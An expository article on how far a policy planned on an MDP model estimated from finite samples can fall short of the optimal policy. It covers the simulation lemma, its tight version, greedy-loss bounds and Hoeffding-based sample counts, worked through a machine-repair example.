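# How far a policy learned from finite data can fall short of the optimal policy

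## The problem: planning with an estimated model

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies agents that act repeatedly in an environment and try to collect as much reward as possible over time. Such an agent rarely starts with an exact description of its environment. A simple approach is to try each action several times, estimate how likely each outcome is, compute the best plan for those estimates, and follow it in the real environment. Because the samples are finite, the estimates are somewhat wrong, and the plan may earn less than the best possible one. The following sections give bounds on that loss and show how many samples are enough to keep it small.

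### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical description of an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- rewards r(s, a), here always between 0 and 1;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay.

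The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

A machine is either healthy or worn, and at every step its owner either runs it or repairs it. Running the machine earns 1 if it is healthy and 0.5 if it is worn, and doesn't change its condition. A repair earns nothing in that step and restores a worn machine with probability 0.2; otherwise it stays worn. The discount factor is 0.9.

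A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The related function Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Values obey the Bellman equation, according to which the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state:

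V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

For a healthy machine that always runs, V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. For a worn machine that always runs, V = 0.5 + 0.9V, so V = 5. If the owner instead repairs a worn machine until the repair succeeds, V = 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8V), so V is about 6.43. Repairing a worn machine is therefore better than running it.

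This policy is also optimal. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning* that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. V⋆ and Q⋆ denote the values of that policy. For the worn machine, V⋆ = 6.43 and Q⋆(worn, run) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.43 = 6.29. Running the worn machine once and repairing it from then on therefore lowers the value by only 0.14. Running it forever lowers the value by 1.43, ten times as much, because the policy repeats the same mistake at every step.

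### The discount factor and the effective horizon

The factor of ten comes from the discount weights 1, γ, γ², …, which add up to 1/(1−γ), a number called the effective horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so it is at most 10 when γ is 0.9 and at most 100 when γ is 0.99. The effective horizon is also the average length, in steps, of a task that stops after each step with probability 1−γ. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the expected undiscounted total reward of this task equals the discounted value of the endless task.

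Discounting also makes the distant future negligible in a precise sense. Suppose that one ignores everything after the first T steps. The rewards left out are at most 1 each, and their weights γ^T, γ^(T+1), … sum to γ^T/(1−γ). Because γ is at most e^−(1−γ), this remainder is no larger than e^−(1−γ)T/(1−γ), and it falls to ε or below as soon as

T ≥ (1/(1−γ)) × ln(1/(ε(1−γ))).

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) calls this the ε-horizon time. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives 23.03, so 24 steps are enough. Reducing ε to 0.1 only doubles the figure, to 47, because ε enters through a logarithm. Raising γ to 0.99 with ε at 1 increases it to 461. A long horizon therefore requires far more steps than a tight tolerance, and the imbalance is even greater for the number of samples an agent needs.

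### Samples and the estimated model

How hard it is to learn P depends on how the agent may collect data. The most convenient source is a generative model, a sampler that takes any state and action and returns the reward and a next state drawn independently from the true transition probabilities. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes it as providing less information than a full table of probabilities but more than a single unbroken run of experience, in which the agent cannot go back to a state it would like to try again. A driving simulator or a game engine can serve as a generative model, but for most real environments it is an idealisation. It removes the problem of exploration, meaning the effort of reaching informative states, and leaves only the question of how much can be learned from the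 samples. Fixed datasets, which may hardly cover some actions, come up later.

Suppose now that the agent draws n samples for every state-action pair. It estimates each transition probability by a frequency:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of the n draws from (s, a) that landed in s′) / n.

The estimated model is the MDP with averages from the data in place of the true transition probabilities and, if rewards are random, the true mean rewards. Much of the theory takes rewards as known, because most of the difficulty lies in the transitions. Certainty equivalence means computing the optimal policy π̂ of the estimated model and then following it in the true environment, as though the estimates were certain.

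The method goes by several names. Kearns and Singh called it the indirect algorithm in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses the older term from control theory, certainty equivalence, and *Bellman Residual Bracketing* calls it empirical planning or the plug-in approach. Although the method is basic, how many samples it needs in the discounted setting was not settled, up to constant factors, until *Bellman Residual Bracketing* appeared in November 2026.

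Certainty equivalence splits learning into a statistical task and a computational one, and the computational one is comparatively easy. Value iteration, the textbook planning procedure, starts from a guess at Q and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation with the best action in each state. Every sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 66 sweeps reduce an initial error of 10 to less than 0.01, however many states there are. We can therefore assume with little harm that the agent solves the estimated model exactly, and consider only the shortfall caused by finite data.

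### The value gap, and what it is easily confused with

The value gap is the largest difference, over all starting states s, between the value of the optimal policy and the value of the learned one:

value gap = max over s of [V⋆(s) − V^π̂(s)].

Both values are for the true environment, so the estimated model affects the gap only by determining π̂. The gap lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The agent cannot compute it from its data, because V⋆ depends on the unknown P. Even if it followed π̂ for a very long time, it would learn only the value of π̂, not V⋆. Theoretical work on this problem therefore derives bounds on the gap.

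The machine example shows how the gap differs from other errors. Suppose the owner knows everything except the success rate of a repair, and makes ten trial repairs on worn machines to estimate it. In the estimated model, running a worn machine is better than repairing it if the estimated rate is below 1/9, and worse if the rate is above 1/9. The true rate is 0.2. All values in the table are for a worn machine, which is the worst starting state.

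| Successes in 10 trials | Estimated success rate | Estimated value of repairing | Policy chosen | Estimated value of that policy | Its true value | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.74 | run | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6.43 | repair | 6.43 | 6.43 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8.18 | repair | 8.18 | 6.43 | 0 |

Error in the model is the distance between P̂ and P. The owner loses nothing when five successes put the estimated rate off by 0.3, but loses 1.43 when one success puts it off by only 0.1. The loss depends on whether the error changes the choice of action, and on how much that choice matters. The contrast becomes extreme in larger problems. If an action can lead to any of a hundred states and the agent has ten samples of it, at least ninety of the estimated probabilities are zero. Kearns and Singh noted in their finite-sample paper that such a model may be "a terrible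 approximation" to the true probabilities and still yield a near-optimal policy. An accurate model is sufficient but not necessary for a small value gap. The simulation lemma, in the next section, makes the sufficiency exact.

Another quantity is the error in the estimated value of one fixed policy, chosen before seeing the data. For "always repair a worn machine", this error is −1.69 in the first row of the table and +1.75 in the last. These errors are almost equal in size, but the value gaps in the two rows are quite different. A bound for one fixed policy also does not directly apply to π̂, because the agent uses the same samples to choose π̂ and to estimate its value. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 4^100 deterministic policies, roughly 1.6 × 10^60, and π̂ is the one with the highest estimated value. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement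 Learning*, therefore treat evaluating a given policy and learning a good one as separate problems with separate proofs.

The same overestimation distorts the estimated model's own forecast, which is the value of π̂ computed with P̂ instead of P. If four actions are all truly worth 5, and each independent estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the largest estimate is 6 in fifteen cases out of sixteen, so the forecast is too high by 0.875 on average. The value gap is still zero because all four actions are equally good. A forecast can also be accurate when the gap is not zero, so agreement between forecast and outcome is no evidence that the gap is small. In the first row of the table, the forecast of 5.00 is exactly right, but π̂ earns 1.43 less than a policy that the estimated model wrongly ranked lower.

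### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Any finite dataset can be unrepresentative by chance. The owner of the machine might see ten failed repairs in a row, which happens about 11% of the time. Guarantees in this field therefore take the form "with probability at least 1−δ, the value gap is at most ε", where the probability is over the draw of the dataset. This probability does not cover chance events when the policy is later used, because the value function already averages over them.

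With ten trials, the owner sees at most one success, and so chooses wrongly, with probability 0.38. With fifty trials, the wrong choice requires five successes or fewer, and its probability drops to 0.048. For this machine, fifty trials therefore ensure a gap of at most 1 with probability at least 0.95. But that calculation uses the true rate of 0.2, which the owner does not know. If the rate were 0.17, the wrong choice would still fall short by slightly more than 1, and the owner would make it about 13% of the time after fifty trials. If the rate were 0.12, the two policies would be hard to tell apart, but the wrong one would fall short by only 0.19. A useful guarantee has to cover every environment of a given size, and the difficult ones are those in which the wrong policy falls short by just over ε and is hard to distinguish from the better one using the data. The guarantee allows a gap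 because finding the exact optimum would mean separating policies whose values are arbitrarily close.

The sample complexity of a method is the number of samples sufficient for such a guarantee, expressed as a function of ε, δ, the effective horizon and the numbers of states and actions. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that sample complexity depends on both how the agent can access the environment and the standard of success.

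Researchers began studying questions of this kind in reinforcement learning in the 1990s. Earlier theory had mostly shown that algorithms reach the optimal policy in the limit of infinite experience. Fiechter (1994), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" criterion from supervised learning to an agent that could always reset to a fixed initial state. At the end of the decade, Kearns and Singh derived finite-sample bounds for certainty equivalence with samples from every state-action pair, and their 2002 paper removed the need for resets. Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, recount how the standard of success changed over this period. Fiechter required a good policy from the initial state, while Kearns and Singh required one from the state where learning stops. With a generative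 model, it is natural to require a small gap from every state.

### The running example

The following sections apply each bound to the same environment, which has S = 100 states and A = 4 actions, and therefore 400 state-action pairs and 40,000 transition probabilities. Rewards lie in [0, 1] and γ = 0.9, so the effective horizon is 10 and no policy is worth more than 10 from any state. The target is a value gap of at most ε = 1, a tenth of that maximum, with a failure probability of at most δ = 0.05. The agent has a generative model and draws n samples from each pair, 400n in total, where n is the unknown to solve for.

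## From model error to value error

A policy's value in the estimated model usually differs from its value in the true environment. The size of the model's error bounds this difference, whatever caused the error, so the results below need no assumptions about sampling.

Two numbers measure the distance between the models. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between a true and an estimated reward, over all state-action pairs. The transition error ε_T is the largest L1 distance between the true and the estimated next-state probabilities of a pair:

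ε_T = max over (s, a) of Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|, where the sum runs over all next states s′.

This distance lies between 0 and 2. It counts misplaced probability twice, once where the model assigns too little and once where it assigns too much, so the largest amount of misplaced probability is ε_T/2. If the owner of the machine estimates the success rate of a repair as 0.1 instead of 0.2, the model's probability of a healthy machine is 0.1 too low and its probability of a worn machine is 0.1 too high, so the misplaced probability is 0.1 and ε_T is 0.2.

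### The simulation lemma

Let V̂^π be the value of policy π in the estimated model. In its usual form, the simulation lemma states that for every policy π and every state s,

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) reproduces the proof below from lecture notes by Nan Jiang. The proof uses only the Bellman equation and the fact that probabilities add up to 1. In each formula, a stands for π(s) and the sums run over s′.

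1. Subtract the Bellman equation of the estimated model from that of the true one: V^π(s) − V̂^π(s) = r(s, a) − r̂(s, a) + γ[Σ P V^π − Σ P̂ V̂^π].
2. Add and subtract Σ P̂ V^π inside the bracket, which becomes Σ (P − P̂)V^π + Σ P̂(V^π − V̂^π). The sum with P − P̂ is the effect of wrong probabilities on the very next step. The sum with V^π − V̂^π is the effect of all later errors.
3. To bound Σ (P − P̂)V^π, note that both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every value leaves the sum unchanged. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). After subtracting the midpoint, no value is larger in size than 1/(2(1−γ)), and the sum is therefore at most ε_T/(2(1−γ)).
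4. Let D be the largest value of |V^π − V̂^π| over all states. The sum Σ P̂(V^π − V̂^π) is an average of such differences, so it is at most D.
5. Together these steps give D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD. Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

The transition term contains the effective horizon twice. One factor, from step 3, is the range of the values, because an agent that lands in the wrong state can lose all the reward it would have earned from then on, which is up to 1/(1−γ). The other, from step 5, appears because the model is wrong at every step and the discount weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1−γ). A reward error is at most ε_R at the step where it occurs and doesn't change which state the agent reaches next, so the reward term contains only the factor from step 5.

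In the running example, with γ = 0.9 and known rewards, the bound is 45ε_T. This guarantees an error of at most 1 in the value of a policy if ε_T ≤ 0.022. With γ = 0.99, the bound would be 4,950ε_T, and the same guarantee would require ε_T to be 110 times smaller.

Kearns and Singh introduced and named the lemma in their 2002 paper on exploration, where they needed to know how often an agent must try the actions in a state before it can rely on its estimates there. They bound the error in each transition probability by α, rather than bounding the L1 distance, and in the proof they work with whole paths of T steps, where T is the ε-horizon time. They first set aside all paths that use a transition with probability below some threshold β. With N states, the agent takes such a path with probability at most βNT, so these paths contribute little to the value. On every remaining path, an absolute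 error of α in a transition probability is a relative error of at most α/β, so over T steps the probability of the path changes by a factor between (1−α/β)^T and (1+α/β)^T. With β = √α, the proof requires α to be of order (ε/(NTG))², where G is the largest possible return over T steps.

This condition is far stricter than the modern one. For the running example, with T = 24 and Kearns and Singh's limit of T on the return, (ε/(NTG))² is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and constants make it smaller still. The modern condition allows an error of 0.00022 in each of the 100 probabilities. According to Lobel and Parr, a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced the condition on single probabilities with one on all the next-state probabilities of a pair together. Recent papers keep that form. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), for example, states it for rewards up to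 any maximum R_max, which multiplies the transition term by R_max.

### An exact formula for the error

The lemma is an inequality and assumes the worst at two points: that misplaced probability always moves the agent between the best and the worst possible state, and that this happens at every step. An exact formula shows what the error really depends on. Assume that the rewards are known, and write the values Q^π(s, a) as one long list with an entry for each state-action pair, which means 400 entries in the running example. The Bellman equation becomes

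Q^π = r + γP^πQ^π, and therefore Q^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹r.

Here I is the identity matrix and P^π contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next when π chooses the actions. The inverse matrix, called the resolvent, equals the sum I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …. Each entry is the expected discounted number of times an agent starting from one pair will visit another, with a visit after t steps weighted by γ^t. Each row adds up to 1/(1−γ).

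The difference between two inverses has a simple form. For any invertible matrices X and Y, X⁻¹ − Y⁻¹ = Y⁻¹(Y − X)X⁻¹. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, applies this with X = I − γP^π and Y = I − γP̂^π. Then Y − X is γ(P^π − P̂^π) and X⁻¹r is Q^π, so

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ(I − γP̂^π)⁻¹(P^π − P̂^π)Q^π = γ(I − γP̂^π)⁻¹(P − P̂)V^π.

The last step holds because averaging Q^π over π's action in the next state gives V^π. Read from right to left, the formula first computes, for each pair, the estimated model's error in the average value of the next state. It then adds up these one-step errors, each weighted by how often the policy visits the pair in the estimated model.

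For the machine, the formula gives the exact error. Suppose the policy always repairs a worn machine, and the success rate of a repair is estimated as 0.1 instead of 0.2. The estimated model shifts a probability of 0.1 from a state worth 10 to one worth 6.43, so its one-step error is 0.1 × 3.57 = 0.357. In that model, an owner with a worn machine expects 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26 discounted repairs. The formula therefore gives 0.9 × 5.26 × 0.357 = 1.69, which is the difference between the true value of 6.43 and the estimated value of 4.74. The simulation lemma uses 10 in place of both 3.57 and 5.26, so its bound is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 9.

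For each pair, (P − P̂)V^π is a single number, although the transition probabilities behind it may have a hundred separate errors. Geometrically, it measures the error of the model in the direction of the value function. Errors in other directions, such as those that shift probability between states of equal value, have no effect at all. Because the rows of the resolvent add up to 1/(1−γ), the formula also gives an inequality:

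max |Q^π − Q̂^π| ≤ (γ/(1−γ)) × max |(P − P̂)V^π|.

In the earlier example, an action has a hundred possible next states and only ten samples. If the states are equally likely, the samples miss at least ninety of them, so the L1 error is at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. If this is true of every state-action pair, the simulation lemma gives a bound of at least 81, which is useless when no value exceeds 10. But if the values of each pair's possible next states differ by at most 0.1, misplacing probability among them changes the average value of the next state by at most 0.1, and the error in Q^π is at most 9 × 0.1 = 0.9.

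### From one policy to the value gap

The simulation lemma compares the same policy in two models. The value gap compares two policies, π⋆ and π̂, in the same true environment. To get from one to the other, add and subtract the values of both policies in the estimated model:

V⋆ − V^π̂ = (V^π⋆ − V̂^π⋆) + (V̂^π⋆ − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the estimated model. Each outer bracket is the error in the value of a single policy, which the simulation lemma bounds. The value gap is therefore at most twice that bound:

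value gap ≤ 2ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(1−γ)².

If one repair in ten trials succeeds, the owner runs the worn machine even though repairing it is better. The brackets are then 6.43 − 4.74 = 1.69, 4.74 − 5 = −0.26 and 5 − 5 = 0, which add up to the gap of 1.43. The model undervalues repairing by 1.69, but 0.26 of this error doesn't add to the gap, because the owner would run the machine at any estimate below 5.

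The factor of 2 allows for a model that undervalues the best policy and overvalues the chosen one at the same time. Both errors can be nearly as large as the bound permits. Suppose that an agent is in a state with a reward of 1 per step and has two actions. The safe action always keeps it there, and the risky action moves it with probability 0.01 to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the estimated model, both actions lead to that second state with probability 0.005, so ε_T is 0.01. The two actions then look equally good, and the agent may pick the risky one, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.17 instead of 10, a loss of 0.83. The simulation lemma limits the error for a single policy to 0.45 and hence the gap to 0.90, so no general bound could be much smaller for this ε_T.

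The target in the running example is a gap of at most 1. The inequality then requires 90ε_T ≤ 1, so the model may misplace at most 0.56% of the probability for any pair. The decomposition needs the model to be accurate only for π⋆ and π̂. But nobody knows π⋆ in advance, and π̂ depends on the model's errors, so the simplest way to cover both is to make the model accurate enough for every policy.

### Acting greedily on estimated values

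The error in estimating Q⋆ can also be used to bound the value gap. Solving the estimated model gives its optimal action values, Q̂⋆, and π̂ is greedy with respect to them, meaning that it picks the action with the highest value in each state. If the estimates are within e of Q⋆ for every state and action, how much value can the greedy policy lose?

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if every estimated optimal value is within e of the true one, a policy that acts greedily on the estimates loses at most 2e/(1−γ) compared with the optimal policy. Researchers were then starting to replace tables of values with approximations, and did not know whether small errors could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Singh and Yee adapted a result from a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas to show that such errors cannot.

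The proof is short. Let L be the largest loss over all states, let s be a state where it occurs, and let b be the greedy action there. The loss at s has two parts:

- Taking b once and acting optimally afterwards costs Q⋆(s, π⋆(s)) − Q⋆(s, b). Since b has the highest estimate, and each of the two estimates is off by at most e, this is at most 2e.
- Following the greedy policy instead of the optimal one from the next state on costs at most L, and the discount factor reduces this to γL.

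Hence L ≤ 2e + γL, so L ≤ 2e/(1−γ). The machine example shows that this bound is tight. For a worn machine, the true action values of repairing and running differ by 0.143. If the estimate for repairing is 0.0714 too low and the estimate for running is 0.0714 too high, the two estimates are tied, and an owner who then runs the machine forever loses 1.43, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.0714/0.1.

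Singh and Yee also give a bound of 2γe/(1−γ) for an estimate of V⋆ instead of Q⋆. This bound is slightly smaller, but it assumes that the agent knows the true transition probabilities when it compares actions. An agent that relies on an estimated model doesn't know them, so an accurate V⋆ is not enough. For example, suppose two actions earn nothing at first, but one leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a state that gives 0 forever. A model that swaps where the two actions lead has the right optimal value in every state, but with γ = 0.9 its policy loses the entire optimal value of 9. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, criticize earlier work on the same grounds for judging models by the error in their optimal values.

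Another caution in Singh and Yee's paper is that a policy with a small loss can still fail completely at its task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal fifty steps away, and γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is worth about 0.005. A policy that never reaches the goal therefore has a loss of only about 0.005.

To apply the bound to certainty equivalence, one needs to know how far Q̂⋆ is from Q⋆. The exact formula provides this too. Because Q̂⋆ is at least as large as Q̂^π⋆, the difference Q⋆ − Q̂⋆ is at most Q^π⋆ − Q̂^π⋆, which equals γ(I − γP̂^π⋆)⁻¹(P − P̂)V⋆. Jamieson derives a lower limit of the same form, with visits counted under π̂ instead of π⋆ but with the same V⋆. In either direction, the error in the action values is therefore at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest one-step error in predicting V⋆. Combining this with Singh and Yee's result gives

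value gap ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)²) × max |(P − P̂)V⋆|.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call this result remarkable because the only predictions that matter are those of the optimal value function. They say it has appeared several times in the literature without becoming well known, and trace it to a 1978 paper by Ward Whitt. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári credit Whitt with the first bound of this kind, and cite it against sceptics who think a model must be accurate everywhere to produce a good policy. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári write that the model has to be accurate "only in an extremely localized way".

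Combining the three-bracket decomposition with the exact formula gives a different bound on the gap, 2γ/(1−γ) times the one-step error in predicting the values of π⋆ and π̂. In the running example, the gap is then at most 1 if the one-step errors are at most 1/18, or about 0.056. The bound through V⋆ requires errors of at most 1/180, because the greedy step adds another factor of the horizon. However, it involves only one value function, V⋆, which is much easier to handle when the errors come from random samples because, unlike V^π̂, it doesn't depend on the estimated model.

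### A tight version of the simulation lemma

The usual lemma gives too loose a bound when model errors are large. With γ = 0.99, exact rewards and ε_T = 0.1, it bounds the error in a policy's value by 495, although every value lies between 0 and 100. This happens because the recursion in the proof adds a further ε_T/2 of misplaced probability at every step. Here that is 0.05 per step, so the total reaches 1 after 20 steps. The recursion keeps adding after that, even though no probability is left to misplace.

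Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much the true state distribution p and the model's distribution p̂ still overlap. The overlap is the sum of min(p, p̂) over all states. Each distribution sums to 1, so each exceeds the overlap by 1 minus the overlap. The L1 distance is the sum of these two excesses, so the overlap equals 1 minus half the L1 distance. After one step from the same state, the overlap is at least 1 − ε_T/2.

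Let two copies of the agent follow the same policy, one in the true environment and one in the estimated model. They start in the same state, and their random transitions are coupled so that they match as often as possible. While the copies are in the same state, each step takes them to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε_T/2. They are therefore still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. The resulting bound on the probability that they have separated never exceeds 1, whereas the running total in the usual proof has no upper limit.

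While the copies are together, their rewards differ by at most ε_R. After they separate, the difference can be as large as 1, but no larger. The expected difference in reward at step t is thus at most

1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)^t.

Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all steps gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

For γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.1, it comes to 100 − 16.8, or about 83.

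The bound cannot be improved in terms of γ, ε_R and ε_T, because the following pair of models attains it. The true environment has a good state that gives a reward of 1 at each step and a bad state that gives 0, and the agent never leaves the state it starts in. In the estimated model, the good state gives 1 − ε_R, and the agent moves from it to the bad state with probability ε_T/2 at each step. The true value of the good state is 1/(1−γ), and its estimated value is (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)). The transition error has the same effect as a lower discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance that the task ends at each step, and a 5% chance of moving to the bad state (ε_T = 0.1) raises this to 5.95%. The effective horizon falls from 100 steps to 16.8.

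The two bounds nearly agree when the errors are small. With exact rewards, let x = γε_T/(2(1−γ)), which is roughly the probability misplaced over one effective horizon if the errors add up. The usual bound is x/(1−γ), and the tight bound is that divided by 1 + x. If x is far below 1, the copies of the agent rarely separate within the horizon, so counting a second separation, which cannot occur, makes almost no difference. Lobel and Parr show more generally that the usual lemma is the first-order Taylor expansion of their bound around zero error, so it is the best bound that is linear in ε_R and ε_T. The table gives both bounds for exact rewards.

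| ε_T | Usual bound, γ = 0.9 | Tight bound, γ = 0.9 | Usual bound, γ = 0.99 | Tight bound, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as evidence that the usual dependence on horizon and error is tight, and concludes that progress must come from better training objectives rather than sharper analysis. This is right only for small errors. Lobel and Parr's main finding is that the usual bound can be far too high when errors are large. Some analyses of fixed-length tasks use a simpler correction. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), for example, adds up the misplaced probability over the H steps but caps the total at 1. With 0.05 misplaced per step, the total reaches the cap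 after 20 steps, while the overlap argument gives 0.64 at that point.

In the running example, doubling the tight bound and setting it equal to 1 allows ε_T to be 0.0117 instead of 0.0111, an improvement of only about 5%. The improvement is the same for any discount factor if the target is a tenth of the maximum value, because such a target forces x to be small. The tight bound matters more for crude models and long horizons, but even there it is tight only for the value of a single policy. For γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.1, doubling it limits the value gap to 166, which again exceeds the largest possible value. With the same γ and ε_T, if the risky action's true drop probability is now 0.1 and the model estimates 0.05 for both actions, an agent that chooses the risky action over the safe one would lose 90.8.

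## What Hoeffding's inequality says about an estimated model

The results so far take the model's error as given. When the model is estimated from samples, its error is random, so we can only bound the probability that it is large. Concentration inequalities bound the probability that an average of random samples is far from its mean. *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1963) proved the one this field uses most.

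### The inequality and its conditions

Let X₁, …, X_n be independent random numbers with the same mean μ, all lying between a and b. For every t > 0, the probability that their average differs from μ by t or more is at most

2e^(−2nt²/(b−a)²).

Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for t gives the more common form. With probability at least 1−δ,

|average − μ| ≤ (b−a) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

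The inequality requires that the samples be independent, that they lie in a bounded interval, and that neither n nor the quantity the agent averages depend on the samples. Nothing else about the distribution matters. A quantity can meet the last condition even if the agent doesn't know it. The optimal value function V⋆ does, because it is a property of the environment and doesn't change with the samples.

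If rewards are random and lie between 0 and 1, the average of 100 samples from one state-action pair is within 0.136 of the true mean reward with probability at least 0.95 (δ = 0.05). With 400 samples, it is within 0.068 with the same probability. Halving this error bound takes four times as many samples because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. At the same δ, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 185 samples, 0.05 takes 738, and 0.01 takes 18,445.

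These numbers are somewhat higher than any particular distribution requires. If the reward is a fair coin flip, the normal approximation gives 96 samples for an error of 0.1, about half as many. Rewards that vary less need fewer still, which Bernstein's inequality, covered later, exploits by using the variance. Bounds that use only the range have little room for improvement. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added some missing factors.

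### Why large errors are so unlikely

The proof works with exponentials of the errors instead of the errors themselves. Let Y_i = X_i − μ and w = b−a.

1. For any λ > 0, the average exceeds μ by at least t exactly when e^(λ(Y₁+…+Y_n)) is at least e^(λnt). A nonnegative random number with mean m is at least c with probability at most m/c (Markov's inequality), so the probability of this event is at most the mean of e^(λ(Y₁+…+Y_n)), divided by e^(λnt).
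2. The samples are independent, so the mean of the product e^(λY₁) × … × e^(λY_n) equals the product of the means.
3. Each of these means is at most e^(λ²w²/8). The exponential function is convex, so for a given mean and range the worst case is a variable that takes only the two extreme values, and for such a variable one can check the bound directly.
4. The probability is therefore at most e^(nλ²w²/8 − λnt). The best choice, λ = 4t/w², turns this into e^(−2nt²/w²).
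5. The same argument covers averages that are too low, which gives the factor of 2.

Only step 3 uses the bounded range, so Agarwal and colleagues extend the inequality to sub-Gaussian variables. These may be unbounded, as long as the mean of e^(λY) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for some number σ and every λ. Rewards with normally distributed noise are an example.

### All state-action pairs at once

An agent needs an accurate estimate for every pair. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several estimates fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. In the running example, with 400 pairs, the agent can allow each estimate a failure probability of 0.05/400 = 0.000125. In the formula, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2SA/δ), which is 9.68 instead of 3.69. The agent then needs 485 samples per pair instead of 185 to estimate all 400 mean rewards to within 0.1. With 10,000 states, and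 so 40,000 pairs, it needs 715 samples per pair.

So few samples are enough only because Hoeffding's bound on the failure probability falls exponentially in n. Chebyshev's inequality, an older bound that uses only the variance, falls as 1/n. For one mean reward and an error of 0.1, it requires 500 samples, less than three times the 185 that Hoeffding's inequality requires. For 400 mean rewards, it requires 200,000 samples per pair.

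The union bound does not require the pairs to be independent, and it is only slightly loose when they are. If each of 400 independent estimates failed with probability exactly 0.000125, the probability of at least one failure would be 0.0488, compared with the union bound of 0.05.

### The average of one fixed function

The bounds on the value gap in the previous section depend on (P − P̂)V, the model's error in predicting the average value of the next state. For a fixed function V, this is the same problem as estimating a mean reward. The n sampled next states have values V(s′₁), …, V(s′_n), which are independent numbers between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Their true mean is Σ P V, and their average is Σ P̂ V. With probability at least 1−δ, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore give, for all pairs at once,

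|(P − P̂)V| ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × √(ln(2SA/δ)/(2n)).

Jamieson, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calls the corresponding bound for fixed-length tasks "the engine behind almost every result" in that lecture. The number of states appears only inside the logarithm. In the running example, the right-hand side is 22/√n, so 485 samples per pair limit the error in a one-step prediction to 1, a tenth of the range of V. This is not the same as a value gap of 1.

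### The whole distribution

The simulation lemma requires a stronger guarantee, a small L1 distance between the true and estimated next-state probabilities. One simple way to bound this distance is to apply Hoeffding's inequality to each probability separately and add up the errors, as Zhang (2025), in *Generative Models*, does for fixed-length tasks. For the discounted problem, this gives a bound of S√(ln(2S²A/δ)/(2n)) for all state-action pairs. By this bound, the agent would need about 1.8 million samples per pair to keep every L1 distance within 0.2, which means misplacing at most a tenth of the probability for any pair.

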